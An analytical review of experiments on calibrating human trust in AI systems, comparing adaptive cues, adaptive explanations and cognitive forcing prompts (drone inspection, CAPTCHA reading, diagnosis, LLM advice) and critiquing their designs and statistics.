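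The timing of the cue may not have mattered much during the storm in the first experiment. Automatic inspection was always the wrong choice then, and people without a cue chose it 78% of the time, so a message at a random moment would usually have followed a mistake. A random message would do more harm in good weather, when most people correctly chose automatic inspection and the message would mostly discourage them from doing so. Detecting miscalibrated trust is therefore likely to be most useful over a whole day of changing weather, when the right choice changes and users who don't adjust can trust the system too much or too little.

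### A cue that is close to advice

Participants could only choose between automatic inspection and inspecting by eye, so showing "This choice might not be a good idea" to someone who had chosen automatic inspection was close to advising them to switch. People might follow that advice without changing their opinion of the drone. Okamura and Yamada use the same choices to measure trust and to judge whether the cue has corrected it, so they can't tell whether people adjusted their trust or just did what the message suggested. They could have found out by asking people, before and after the cue, how often they expected the drone to be right.

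Some evidence suggests that people were not simply obeying the cues. Among those given the verbal cue, detections of over-trust fell from 48% at the ninth checkpoint to 7% at the fifteenth. People who inspected by eye in a storm got no cues, so many in this group must have kept doing so without a new reminder. They may have come to trust the drone less, or they may just have remembered the advice.

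Okamura writes that he made the message in the flight experiment indirect so that people would reconsider their decision instead of following the cue blindly. People didn't always follow it, since those with the verbal cue in the first experiment still used automatic inspection on 37% of stretches in the storm. But even with softer wording, the message implied which button to press. A cue such as "The weather has changed" wouldn't, so it would be a better test of whether people can recalibrate for themselves.

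### Why not reassign the task?

Detecting over-trust requires knowing that the user is better at the task than the machine. In these experiments, the researchers programmed the system to treat people as better in storms and the drone as better in good weather. A system programmed this way could give every stretch in the storm to the person. By the earlier calculation, accuracy would then be 86% instead of the 73% expected with the verbal cue, and users would not need to calibrate their trust.

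Okamura argues that the user is fully responsible for the outcome and must therefore always make the final decision. The system only suggests that she reconsider. This is reasonable for medical diagnosis, one of his intended applications, because a doctor is responsible for the diagnosis and may have information about the patient that the software lacks. It is less compelling for a pothole survey, where an employer could decide in advance who inspects which roads in the rain.

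A better argument for cues is that the system may misjudge whether the person or the machine is more accurate. Okamura and Yamada suggest estimating a machine's success rate from its sensors and algorithms, and a person's from the task and conditions or from practice sessions. Such estimates could be wrong for a particular user. In the follow-up with two changes of weather, participants were right 83% of the time on average in good weather, and the drone 88%. Some participants were probably more accurate than the drone, but they would still have got a cue for repeatedly choosing manual inspection. They were free to ignore it, but would have had no choice if the system had reassigned the task.

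The figures from the first experiment show what a mistaken cue might cost. If someone follows a correct cue in the storm, her chance of getting the next stretch right rises from 50% to 86%, a gain of 36 points. If she follows a mistaken cue in good weather, it falls from 90% to about 81%, a loss of 9 points. On accuracy alone, following cues pays as long as more than

9 / (9 + 36) = 20%

of them are correct. Even a poor detector would be useful here. The balance could be very different in a car, where a driver who takes over at the wrong moment might cause a crash that the automation would have avoided.

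If users follow every cue, cues have much the same effect as reassignment, only later. They are better than reassignment only if users can tell correct cues from mistaken ones, so users have to calibrate their trust in the cues.

Okamura argues that this problem doesn't arise in his design. The component that detects misplaced trust, which he calls the trust calibration AI, has no visible identity, so users don't know that it exists and can't trust or distrust it. But people can judge a message without knowing where it comes from. An operator may start to ignore the cues if she checks the road after each one and keeps finding that the drone was right, as people ignore an alarm that keeps going off for no reason. She might also stop relying on the detector if it stays silent while the drone makes mistakes. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) notes that, in earlier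 research on automated aids, false alarms and misses affected people's behaviour differently. Okamura and Yamada's participants had little reason to distrust the cue, because the researchers controlled the weather and the drone's accuracy, so the system always had correct information about which method was better on average.

Okamura acknowledges in his suggestions for future research that giving the component a visible interface might raise the question of whether people trust it. A later method by Fukuchi and Yamada predicts whether a cue would improve the user's choice before giving it. A system could avoid some unnecessary cues this way, but the user would still have to decide whether to believe the remaining ones.

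## Later experiments in which the system chooses when to intervene

Okamura and Yamada's drone experiments did not settle whether the timing of a cue matters. Later experiments have compared well-timed help with help given at other moments, or with the same help on every task. They also show how hard it is for a system to estimate a user's trust in it.

### Predicting what a cue will do

A cue that follows a mistake is wasted on a user who was about to change her mind anyway. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, describe a method that decides whether to give a cue before the user chooses. For each task, it estimates three probabilities:

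- p, the chance that the machine will succeed
- r₀, the chance that the user will give the task to the machine if she gets no cue
- r₁, the chance that she will do so if she gets one

The method aims to bring the user's reliance close to the machine's chance of success. It therefore measures the benefit of a cue as

|r₀ − p| − |r₁ − p|

Suppose the machine has a 0.2 chance of success, and the user would rely on it with probability 0.7 without a cue and 0.3 with one. The gap between reliance and success is 0.5 without the cue and 0.1 with it, so the benefit of the cue is 0.4. The system gives the cue if the benefit is greater than a threshold that the designer sets. With a threshold of zero, it gives every cue that is predicted to help, but with a threshold of 0.5, it would withhold this one.

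The inequality in the paper's formula is reversed, which would withhold the most helpful cues. This is probably a mistake, because according to the text a higher threshold leaves out more cues, and one of the paper's examples agrees with the text. At one participant's fifth task, predicted reliance was about 96% with or without a cue, and the method gave none. At the sixth, the machine had an 85% chance of success, predicted reliance was 66% with a cue and 35% without, and the method gave one. With the inequality as printed, any threshold that allowed a cue at the sixth task would also have allowed one at the fifth.

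To test the method, Fukuchi and Yamada showed people 60 images of distorted letters and digits, like those websites use to check that a visitor is human. For each image, people either typed the characters themselves or left the job to software. The software was right on 90% of one set of images, 60% of a second and none of two others, which Fukuchi and Yamada had kept out of its training. They mixed the sets so that the software was right half the time overall. The cue was the software's confidence in its reading of the image.

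The researchers first collected choices from 151 people who saw the confidence figure on randomly chosen images, ranging from none to all of them. They used these choices to train a neural network to predict reliance from the image, the person's earlier choices and the cues the person had seen. The network correctly predicted 81.6% of choices in data held back from training. They then recruited 91 new people, excluded 39 who failed questions about the instructions, and used the method to choose cues for the remaining 52.

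The measure of success was the F-score, which combines the share of the images people gave to the software that it read correctly with the share of the images it could read that people gave to it. With random timing, people's scores fell as they got fewer cues. With predicted timing, the number of cues made little difference, and the two patterns differed significantly (p = 0.007). So timing seems to matter, at least when people get few cues.

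The main weakness is that participants were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of timing. The people with random timing were the 151 from the earlier data collection, and the later group was somewhat younger and had more men (73%, compared with 60%). A difference between the groups could explain part of the result, but only if it mattered more the fewer cues people got.

The experiment also doesn't show that selective cues are better than a continuous display. Participants who saw the confidence figure at random times did better the more often they saw it, and the method kept scores from falling when it left figures out. This is useful if, for example, a robot has to speak each figure aloud. Many participants probably didn't need a figure every time, since 21 of the 45 who commented said they had used visual features, such as a blue background, to judge what the software could read.

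Another problem is that the method is designed to bring the user's reliance close to the machine's chance of success. If that chance is 0.2 and the user is usually right on her own, the ideal reliance is zero, not 0.2. A cue that would lower reliance from 0.3 to 0.05 would widen the gap from 0.1 to 0.15, so the method would withhold it. But people in this experiment were right on 84% of the images they read themselves, and at that rate the cue would raise expected accuracy from 65% to 81%. Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that the method ignores the user's own ability, which Okamura and Yamada's rule takes into account.

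### The same delay with and without a reason

*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) paired participants, which is a stricter test of timing, to study a writing assistant. People wrote an essay about the four-day working week with an assistant that at first would only coach them. In one group, the option to have the assistant write text appeared once a person's draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. Each person in a second group was matched with someone in the first, and the option was due to appear after the same number of minutes as it had for their match, whatever their own draft contained. Everyone then looked for errors in eight passages without AI help.

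People who had unlocked the option through their own work sent the assistant more prompts (an average of 7.7, compared with 5.4) and finished searching for errors faster. They judged the passages about as accurately, but were better at identifying the kind of error they had found. This suggests that responding to what a user has done can have benefits beyond those of a delay alone.

The comparison has several flaws, though. Su and colleagues recruited the second group later, and only 60 of its 94 members got the option before they finished. Fourteen missed it because of a software fault, and 16 people got it before they had written anything. A progress indicator on their screens replayed the matched person's progress, which may have confused people whose own drafts hadn't changed. The experiment is also about effort in writing, so it bears only indirectly on trust.

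### Explanations that depend on trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested whether explanations work better when the system chooses them according to the user's trust. Each participant worked through 30 problems. On each one, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI system's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

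Lay people chose between two answers to school science questions, and doctors chose between four diagnoses for artificial patients. On their own, the lay people were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. The system was right on 71% of problems, and its confidence figures were accurate. Some lay people instead used an overconfident version that was right on 64%. Each condition had 30 lay people or 20 doctors.

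Trust made a large difference to the doctors' errors. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the system's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These rates cover cases in which the doctor's first answer differed from the system's. Across the three settings, the level of trust correlated with over-reliance at between 0.50 and 0.78, and with under-reliance at between −0.74 and −0.90. These correlations are based on averages for each level of trust, so the link in individual decisions must be weaker.

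Srinivasan and Thomason tried two kinds of explanation. When a user's trust was below 5, the system added a supporting explanation, a few sentences arguing for its answer. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, which kept the same answer but gave one or two reasons it might be wrong. The language model GPT-4o wrote both kinds for every possible answer, so wrong answers also got supporting explanations, which were meant to be as convincing as those for correct answers.

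The table compares these explanations with no explanation, at the moments when the system would intervene. The ranges cover the three settings, and the combined rate is the over-reliance rate plus the under-reliance rate.

| Explanation | Shown when trust was | Error it was meant to reduce | Combined rate | Accuracy of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | below 5 | under-reliance fell 13–31% | fell 9–38% | rose 10–19% |
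| Counter | above 8 | over-reliance fell 10–23% | fell 19–36% | rose 8–20% |

All the improvements with counter-explanations were significant, and so were most of those with supporting explanations. In at least one setting, the combined rate fell by more than over-reliance fell in any setting, so people there must also have rejected correct advice less often. Counter-explanations therefore did more than make people suspicious. Having reasons on both sides may have led them to think about the advice.

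Srinivasan and Thomason also gave some users both kinds of explanation, each at a different level of trust. Across all problems, this group had the highest accuracy and the lowest combined rate, among doctors and among lay people using the system with accurate confidence figures.

Part of the benefit of supporting explanations may have come from an added delay. Users who saw an explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering, while users without one could answer at once.

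### Adaptive help and constant help

When participants got the same kind of explanation on every problem, the results were mostly worse than with adaptive explanations. Doctors were less accurate overall with constant supporting explanations than with no explanations. Among lay people using the system with accurate confidence figures, these explanations increased under-reliance when trust was low. Constant counter-explanations helped less than adaptive ones, and with the overconfident system, people with high trust did worse with them than with no explanations.

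Srinivasan and Thomason conclude that adaptive explanations are more useful. But they tested adaptive explanations for significance only against no explanation, not against constant explanations, so the evidence that the timing helps is weaker than the evidence that the explanations help.

It is also unclear why the two groups should differ. At a moment of low trust, users in both the adaptive group and the constant group see a supporting explanation, so any difference between them has to come from what they saw earlier or from chance. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who constantly get explanations see many misleading ones and stop believing them, and that they read counter-explanations less closely when one comes with every answer. If so, adaptive explanations may work better because they are rarer. Comparing the adaptive group with a group that got as many explanations at random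 moments would have shown whether matching them to the user's trust mattered.

Another reason for caution is that an explanation can change a user's trust, and so which of her later decisions count as high-trust moments. If counter-explanations lower the trust of the less committed users, the high-trust moments in the two groups will come from different kinds of people. Comparing accuracy across all the problems avoids this difficulty. By that measure, adaptive explanations also did better in almost every case, but the gains were smaller, and Srinivasan and Thomason did not test them for significance.

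The other reason is that these rates pool decisions from different people, so someone whose trust was nearly always low contributed far more low-trust decisions than others did. Srinivasan and Thomason also averaged each person's rates and found similar trends, but in most conditions fewer than 10 people had made enough decisions at low or high trust to be included.

The researchers also tested pauses on the science questions. When trust was high, users had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the system's answer before giving their own. This reduced the combined rate and improved accuracy. When trust was low, a message said that the AI was thinking for 10 seconds before its answer appeared, which helped little. The message was also false, since the system did no extra reasoning, so a designer who wants well-founded trust could hardly use it even if it worked. No group got the pause on every problem,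 so this experiment can't show whether limiting it to moments of high trust made any difference.

### A real language model

The experimenters had set the simulated system's accuracy and confidence, so Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the science task with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024. The model answered each question ten times. Users saw its most frequent answer, along with a confidence score equal to the share of the ten answers that matched it. When trust was low, users also saw one of the model's own lines of reasoning for that answer, and when trust was high, they saw its reasoning for the other answer. Thirty people had this help and thirty did not.

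| | No explanations | Adaptive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

The improvements were about as large as with the simulated system. But this experiment had no group with constant explanations, so it adds no evidence about the effect of timing. The counter-explanations were also missing in a case where they could matter most. If the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times, it had produced no reasoning for the other answer, so a trusting user saw only 100% confidence.

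Newer models make fewer mistakes on school science, which would change when intervening is useful. A trust level of 9 out of 10 is excessive for a system that is right 64% of the time but may be about right for one that is right 95% of the time. Srinivasan and Thomason used a threshold of 8 regardless of the system's accuracy, so strictly speaking their method detected high trust rather than over-trust. They suggest that future work compare trust with the system's actual trustworthiness.

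### Asking users and predicting their answers

In all of these experiments, the system relied on trust ratings that people gave after every problem. Asking for the ratings seems to have been harmless. In a separate check, Srinivasan and Thomason found that people who rated their trust were right 61.9% of the time and people who didn't were right 60.2%, with similar rates of over-reliance and under-reliance. But a doctor is unlikely to rate the software after every patient for years, and her ratings might become careless if she did.

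Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict users' trust from the record of each session instead of asking users to report it. They tested five methods, including taking the system's accuracy on the last five problems and updating an estimate after each success or failure. On 30 new users, the correlations between predicted and reported trust ranged from 0.25 to 0.51. The best F-scores were 0.50 for detecting low trust and about 0.50 for detecting high trust.

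An F-score of 0.50 is too low for precise timing. Suppose a user's trust is high on 20 of 100 problems, and the detector also picks out 20. It would be right about 10 of them, so half of the counter-explanations would come at the wrong moment, and the user would get none on half of the problems that called for one. Nobody in these experiments received explanations based on predicted trust, so we don't know how much of the benefit would remain. Most of it might if mistimed explanations only wasted a little time, but the results with constant explanations suggest that they can also do harm.

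*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* reports much better predictions of trust. In its experiments, 16 engineers and scientists each worked with two image classifiers. For each image, the classifier could request help, and the participant decided whether to label the image herself. A neural network predicted her trust from the classifier's accuracy, its confidence, and whether she had followed its requests. The network's mean squared error was 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, so its predictions were typically off by about two points.

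The ratings may have been easier to predict. Participants rated their cumulative trust, and the screen showed their previous rating and their average so far, so their ratings probably changed slowly. Each round had eight participants, all from the same company, so it is also hard to know whether the network would work as well on other people.

The way that system used what it learned about people is also questionable. In the first round, it became less likely to request help after a participant refused a request, and more likely after she stepped in uninvited. The system therefore adapts to the user's habits even when those habits are bad. A participant who trusts the classifier too much and keeps refusing will get fewer requests, though she needs them most. In the second round, the system instead used a network to predict whether the participant would help, which could have the same drawback.

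### Detecting reliance from behaviour

A system may not need to estimate how much a user trusts it if it can predict what the user will do. Fukuchi and Yamada predicted users' choices directly, and an accuracy of about 82% was enough to make selective cues useful. Choices are also easy to record without interrupting the user, though they don't show the user's reasons.

Another approach is to identify people who tend to rely too much. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that a person's rate of over-reliance stayed stable throughout a study but correlated only slightly with personality traits. Behavior early in a session could therefore be a much better predictor of over-reliance than a personality questionnaire. According to Srinivasan and Thomason, Swaroop and colleagues later used probe questions to estimate how likely someone was to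 over-rely. A hospital could do something similar by mixing a few old cases with known diagnoses into a doctor's work.

If over-reliance is mainly a stable habit, whom the system intervenes with may matter more than when it intervenes. This could partly explain why the adaptive explanations worked, since people whose trust was always high would have received counter-explanations on nearly every problem. An experiment could separate the two effects by comparing explanations that follow each person's trust from problem to problem with explanations that depend only on that person's average trust.

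### Signals from the body

Detecting trust from physiological signals requires neither questions nor a record of choices, and it might work before the user acts. *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) predicts trust from facial images and skin conductance. Its models did better with data from six to three seconds before a decision than with data from the last three seconds. If this result holds in other settings, a system would have a few seconds to show a cue before an unwise choice, as Drnec and colleagues hoped.

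The equipment is a serious obstacle. To model trust in health information, *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) used an eye tracker attached to the monitor, along with sensors for heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature. A car could have a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, but few office workers would wear body sensors to use a chatbot.

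It is also uncertain what such signals measure. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, point out that heart rate reflects stress, which isn't necessarily a sign of low trust. A doctor's heart may beat faster because the patient is very ill, even if she trusts the software. Self-reports are at least about trust, and choices are what the designer ultimately wants to change.

### Knowing when trust is misplaced

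To tell whether a user's trust is misplaced, a system must compare that trust with its own reliability. Ding and colleagues built a chatbot that does this during a conversation. It estimates trust mostly from whether the user adopts its answers, giving less weight to the user's ratings, and then subtracts an estimate of its own trustworthiness. Both estimates are on a scale from 0 to 1, so if trust is 0.8 and trustworthiness is 0.5, the gap is 0.3. If the gap is above a set threshold, the chatbot warns the user and prompts its language model to change how it responds.

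Ding and colleagues tried the chatbot in 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, with 144 recorded steps. The estimate of trustworthiness started from a general benchmark score, which may be a poor measure of how well a model handles a particular legal question. It then depended on a human observer's judgment of each intervention. The researchers had also planned for the system to respond more readily when the stakes were higher, but it didn't.

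The chatbot's policy was to give an explanation when it detected over-trust. Corrections narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in all six cases where they occurred, but that is a small number and there was no comparison group. The gap can also narrow without any change in the user's trust, because a correction that improves the answer makes the same level of trust more appropriate.

Srinivasan and Thomason told participants the right answer after every problem, so their trust kept changing in response to the system's performance. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that, over repeated conversations, people adjusted their reliance to the quality of an AI adviser's help only when they learned the right answers. Otherwise, a model that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The people who most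 need an intervention may therefore be those who never find out how the system has performed, and these methods are also hardest to test on them.

In ordinary use, neither the user nor the system knows the right answer. The system can only estimate the probability that its answer is right, so how well it times an intervention depends on how accurate that estimate is. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* compared two image classifiers that were both right on 80% of images. One estimated its confidence by a standard method, and the other by a method trained to recognize its errors. In the first round, participants working with the second classifier missed an average of 2.4 errors, compared with 4.8 for the first, and took over unnecessarily 4.1 times, compared with 9.4. Both classifiers adapted their requests to the user, so the difference came from the quality of the confidence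 estimates. No known method guarantees accurate estimates, especially when a complex system faces a new situation.

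## Experiments on prompts given to every user

A system that prompts every user on every task doesn't need to estimate their trust. It might make people give their own answer before they see its advice, or make them wait before they can accept it. Adaptive prompts, which appear only when the system detects misplaced trust, should be compared with these, because a detector is worth building only if it works better than showing the same prompt to everyone.

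### Fast and slow thinking

These prompts are based on dual-process theory, which holds that people make decisions in two ways. System 1 thinking is fast and automatic and relies on rules of thumb. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and people use it much less because it takes effort. For example, a drone operator who has seen forty good inspections may use System 1 and accept the next one because the drone is usually right. An operator using System 2 would compare the drone's result with the road image.

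In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people rarely think through each recommendation and explanation from an AI system. Instead, they form a general view of the system's competence and rely on that, and they may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. If so, a better explanation won't help someone who doesn't engage with it.

In the cost-benefit account of checking, people choose to skip an explanation, and that choice is sometimes sensible. Dual-process theory describes skipping as more of a default, so an interruption might make people less likely to skip even if checking still takes as much effort.

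Clinicians already used interruptions of this kind, called cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and a requirement to rule out an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that these improve diagnoses more than teaching clinicians about biases in advance does.

### The same explanations at a different moment

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs with 199 people. For each picture of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and then a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI system suggested both. In a quarter of the pictures, it failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrate, so it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

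With ordinary explanations, people saw the suggestions at once, along with estimates of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. One version also displayed the system's confidence when it was unsure. The forcing designs used the same explanations but changed when people saw them:

- people answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer
- people waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image
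- people saw the advice only if they clicked a button

Each participant worked with two randomly chosen designs, which could include one with no AI help. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to remove. Its first row is calculated from the others.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
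| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right on all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance, from 64% to 48%. People who stopped following the wrong advice mostly found the right ingredient, since the share who made some other mistake hardly changed. People using these designs also seem to have become slightly better at telling good advice from bad, as d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. But they still did much worse than people without AI on the pictures where the AI was wrong, and forcing removed less than half of the difference.

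The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues gives more direct evidence on whether transparency is enough than most experiments on explanations do. People in both conditions could read the same explanations, and they relied on the AI less when the design gave them time or reason to think first. The version with a button complicates this result, because people who never clicked to see the AI's advice had none to over-rely on. There were no significant differences among the three forcing designs.

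Forcing did not improve overall performance. In the table, it raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. The five-point loss could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing would make people less accurate overall with any system that is right more than about 80% of the time.

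The benefit was also smaller for the complete decision, which included picking the best replacement. Over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not significant, but correct answers when the AI was wrong rose significantly, from 3% to 9%.

### What users thought of it

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than ordinary explanations (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but neither difference was significant.

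Buçinca and colleagues' main claim about ratings is that a design users like may not protect them from the AI's errors. They base it on correlations showing that people handled those errors worst when they trusted and liked the system most. But a person who trusts the system more will probably accept more of its errors whatever the design, so the correlations may reflect differences between people as much as differences between designs.

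Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether forcing helps some people more than others. They measured need for cognition, a stable trait of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median.

| | High need for cognition: explanations | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: explanations | Low: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
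| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Right complete decision when the AI was wrong | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |

They conclude that forcing mainly benefited people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, and warn that it could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The results for complete decisions support this, since only that group improved significantly. The results for choosing an ingredient are weaker evidence, because over-reliance fell by about a quarter in both groups. Only one fall was significant, but that doesn't show that the falls differed.

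Somewhat surprisingly, people who enjoy thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs less. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who enjoy it less might accept stricter prompts and benefit more from them.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) cite this experiment in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* as showing that people with a low need for cognition are more likely to over-rely. The table suggests the opposite. With ordinary explanations, these people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong choices but made a different mistake more often (38% of the time, compared with 16%).

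Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *AI Watchdog* also describes an experiment in which people saw only part of the AI's solution and had to work out the rest. They relied on wrong answers less than people with no explanation did, but showing the complete solution worked better.

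### Prompts attached to a language model's advice

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three changes to a language model's advice with 400 people. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice that GPT-4o had written beforehand and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

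One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw it with a disclaimer asking them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. A third saw it with red or pink highlighting on words the model had generated with low confidence. A fourth saw advice that gave arguments for an answer without stating it, or a calculation without the last step.

The table covers the logic questions where a person's first answer differed from the advice. The d′ values are calculated from the percentages.

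| Advice | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

With highlighting, people mostly accepted less advice overall. They accepted wrong advice 18 percentage points less often and correct advice 14 points less often, although the drop for correct advice was not statistically significant. If half the advice is right, they make an appropriate choice 57% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw unchanged advice. If 90% of it were right and people responded in the same way, the figures would be 53% with highlighting and 64% without. A designer who tested the highlighting only on a weak model could therefore make people worse at using a good one.

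Only the disclaimer significantly improved the measure that Bo and colleagues use for appropriate reliance, which is

share of correct advice accepted / share of wrong advice accepted

The ratio of the acceptance rate for correct advice to the rate for wrong advice rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). This ratio can be high even when a prompt makes people so suspicious that they reject most good advice. Someone who accepts 10% of correct advice and 5% of wrong advice scores 2.0, higher than any group here, despite rejecting 90% of the correct advice. The disclaimer's result doesn't have this problem, since people accepted less wrong advice and slightly more correct advice.

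It didn't carry over to the jars, though. Here Bo and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 600, sees advice of 800 and settles on 650 has moved a quarter of the way to the advice, which is a weight of 0.25. None of the three changes improved the ratio, whether Bo and colleagues counted any movement toward the advice as reliance, only movement of more than halfway, or only movement almost all the way. Across both tasks, there were 12 comparisons, some of them overlapping, so one result with p = 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

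Leaving out the last step of the calculation had the clearest effect on the jar task. Counting any movement towards the advice as following it, people followed 67% of the helpful advice instead of 91%, and 57% of the unhelpful advice instead of 85%. Their d′, which measures how well they told helpful advice from unhelpful, was about 0.3 in both cases, so they were less influenced by advice but no better at judging which to follow. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people thought the sum wasn't worth the effort. If so, the prompt didn't make those people think about the advice at all.

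The experiment may understate the effect of cognitive forcing, because every group, including the one with unchanged advice, had to answer alone first. Answering alone first was one of Buçinca and colleagues' three forcing designs, so Bo and colleagues were testing the effect of adding a further prompt to it, as they partly acknowledge.

All three prompts made people rate the advice as less helpful, and highlighting also lowered ratings of its accuracy. Relative to the time they had spent on their first answer, people spent nearly twice as long on the jar advice when it lacked the final step. The disclaimer added little time. It was also the only prompt that made people's confidence rise significantly less after they followed wrong advice on the logic questions than after they followed correct advice.

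A one-sentence disclaimer is easy to add, but any improvement in reliance may not last. Each person saw the disclaimer on only four questions, and Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore it. Blanchard and colleagues report weak and mixed results for general warnings. In one experiment, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

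### Questions about an AI's plan

Judging a report written by a language model is harder than accepting or rejecting one answer, because the reader may have to assess several hundred words and the approach behind them. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts for this situation with 214 people. Each person reviewed the same five pieces of AI-written work, such as an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article, along with the plan the AI had followed for each. Three of the plans had a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps, and these errors carried over into the drafts.

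Participants rated how ready the work was to use, then answered a prompt, rated it again and wrote feedback. There were four conditions:

| Condition | People | What participants did before the second rating |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | identified an assumption behind at least one step of the plan |
| What-if | 50 | picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed |
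| Both | 59 | answered the assumptions prompt, then the what-if prompt |
| No prompt | 60 | clicked a button to proceed |

These prompts force a particular kind of thinking, whereas Buçinca and colleagues' designs only changed when people saw the advice.

Ghosh and colleagues used participants' feedback to measure over-reliance, which meant accepting work that contained an error, and under-reliance, which meant rejecting sound work. The assumptions group had the lowest rates of both. This is consistent with participants having become better at telling good work from bad, since suspicion alone would have raised under-reliance.

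But the statistics only weakly support the paper's conclusion that the assumptions prompt reduced over-reliance most effectively. The only significant difference in over-reliance was between the assumptions group and the what-if group, which had the highest rate. Neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt. No differences in under-reliance were significant. The experiment gives some reason to prefer the assumptions prompt to the what-if prompt, but doesn't establish that either is better than no prompt.

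The paper also reports an analysis that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, but its results contradict the main ones. In the adjusted analysis, accuracy was 33% with the assumptions prompt, 42% with both prompts, 52% with no prompt and 58% with the what-if prompt, which reverses the order in the main results. People also did better on work that contained errors in the adjusted analysis, but worse in the main results. Both contradictions would disappear if the adjusted analysis had counted mistakes instead of correct judgments, but the paper does not say that it did.

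Even if the advantage of the assumptions prompt is real, some of it may come from the information in the prompt, which is partly an explanation of the plan. GPT-4o wrote a specific multiple-choice question for each step of the plan, with a suggested assumption and a distractor, whereas the what-if prompt used a fixed template. Someone who reads that a step assumes all reviews are equally reliable learns something about the plan and also has to think about it.

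As in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings were a poor guide to which prompts worked. People found the two prompts together significantly more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance. It was also more mentally demanding than the assumptions prompt. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that several prompts in a row may divide people's attention.

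In separate interviews, 12 people tried the assumptions prompt, the what-if prompt and no prompt. The prompts often led them to read steps of the plan they had skipped and to go back to the source material. One person preferred no prompt and said the what-if prompt had interrupted their thinking. A prompt designed for people without a method of checking can disrupt a user like this, who already has one.

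### Prompting everyone or only some people

A prompt shown to everyone reaches every user who over-trusts the system, but it also takes time from users whose trust is about right. Whether it is worth using a detector to choose who sees the prompt depends on how the time saved compares with the harm from missing some users who over-trust.

Suppose a user makes 100 decisions and over-trusts the system on 20 of them. Each prompt takes 30 seconds, as in Buçinca and colleagues' waiting design. Suppose also that a detector flags 20 decisions as over-trust and is correct on 10 of them, which roughly matches how well Srinivasan and Thomason could predict high trust.

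| When the system prompts | Prompts given | Prompts during over-trust | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every decision | 100 | 20 | 50 minutes |
| When the detector finds over-trust | 20 | 10 | 10 minutes |
| On 20 random decisions | 20 | 4 | 10 minutes |

If a prompt during over-trust saves B minutes on average by preventing errors, the detector is worth using when

10 × B > 10

so B only has to be more than one minute. Prompting on every decision reaches the 10 cases that the detector misses but takes another 40 minutes, so it is better than the detector only if

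10 × B > 40

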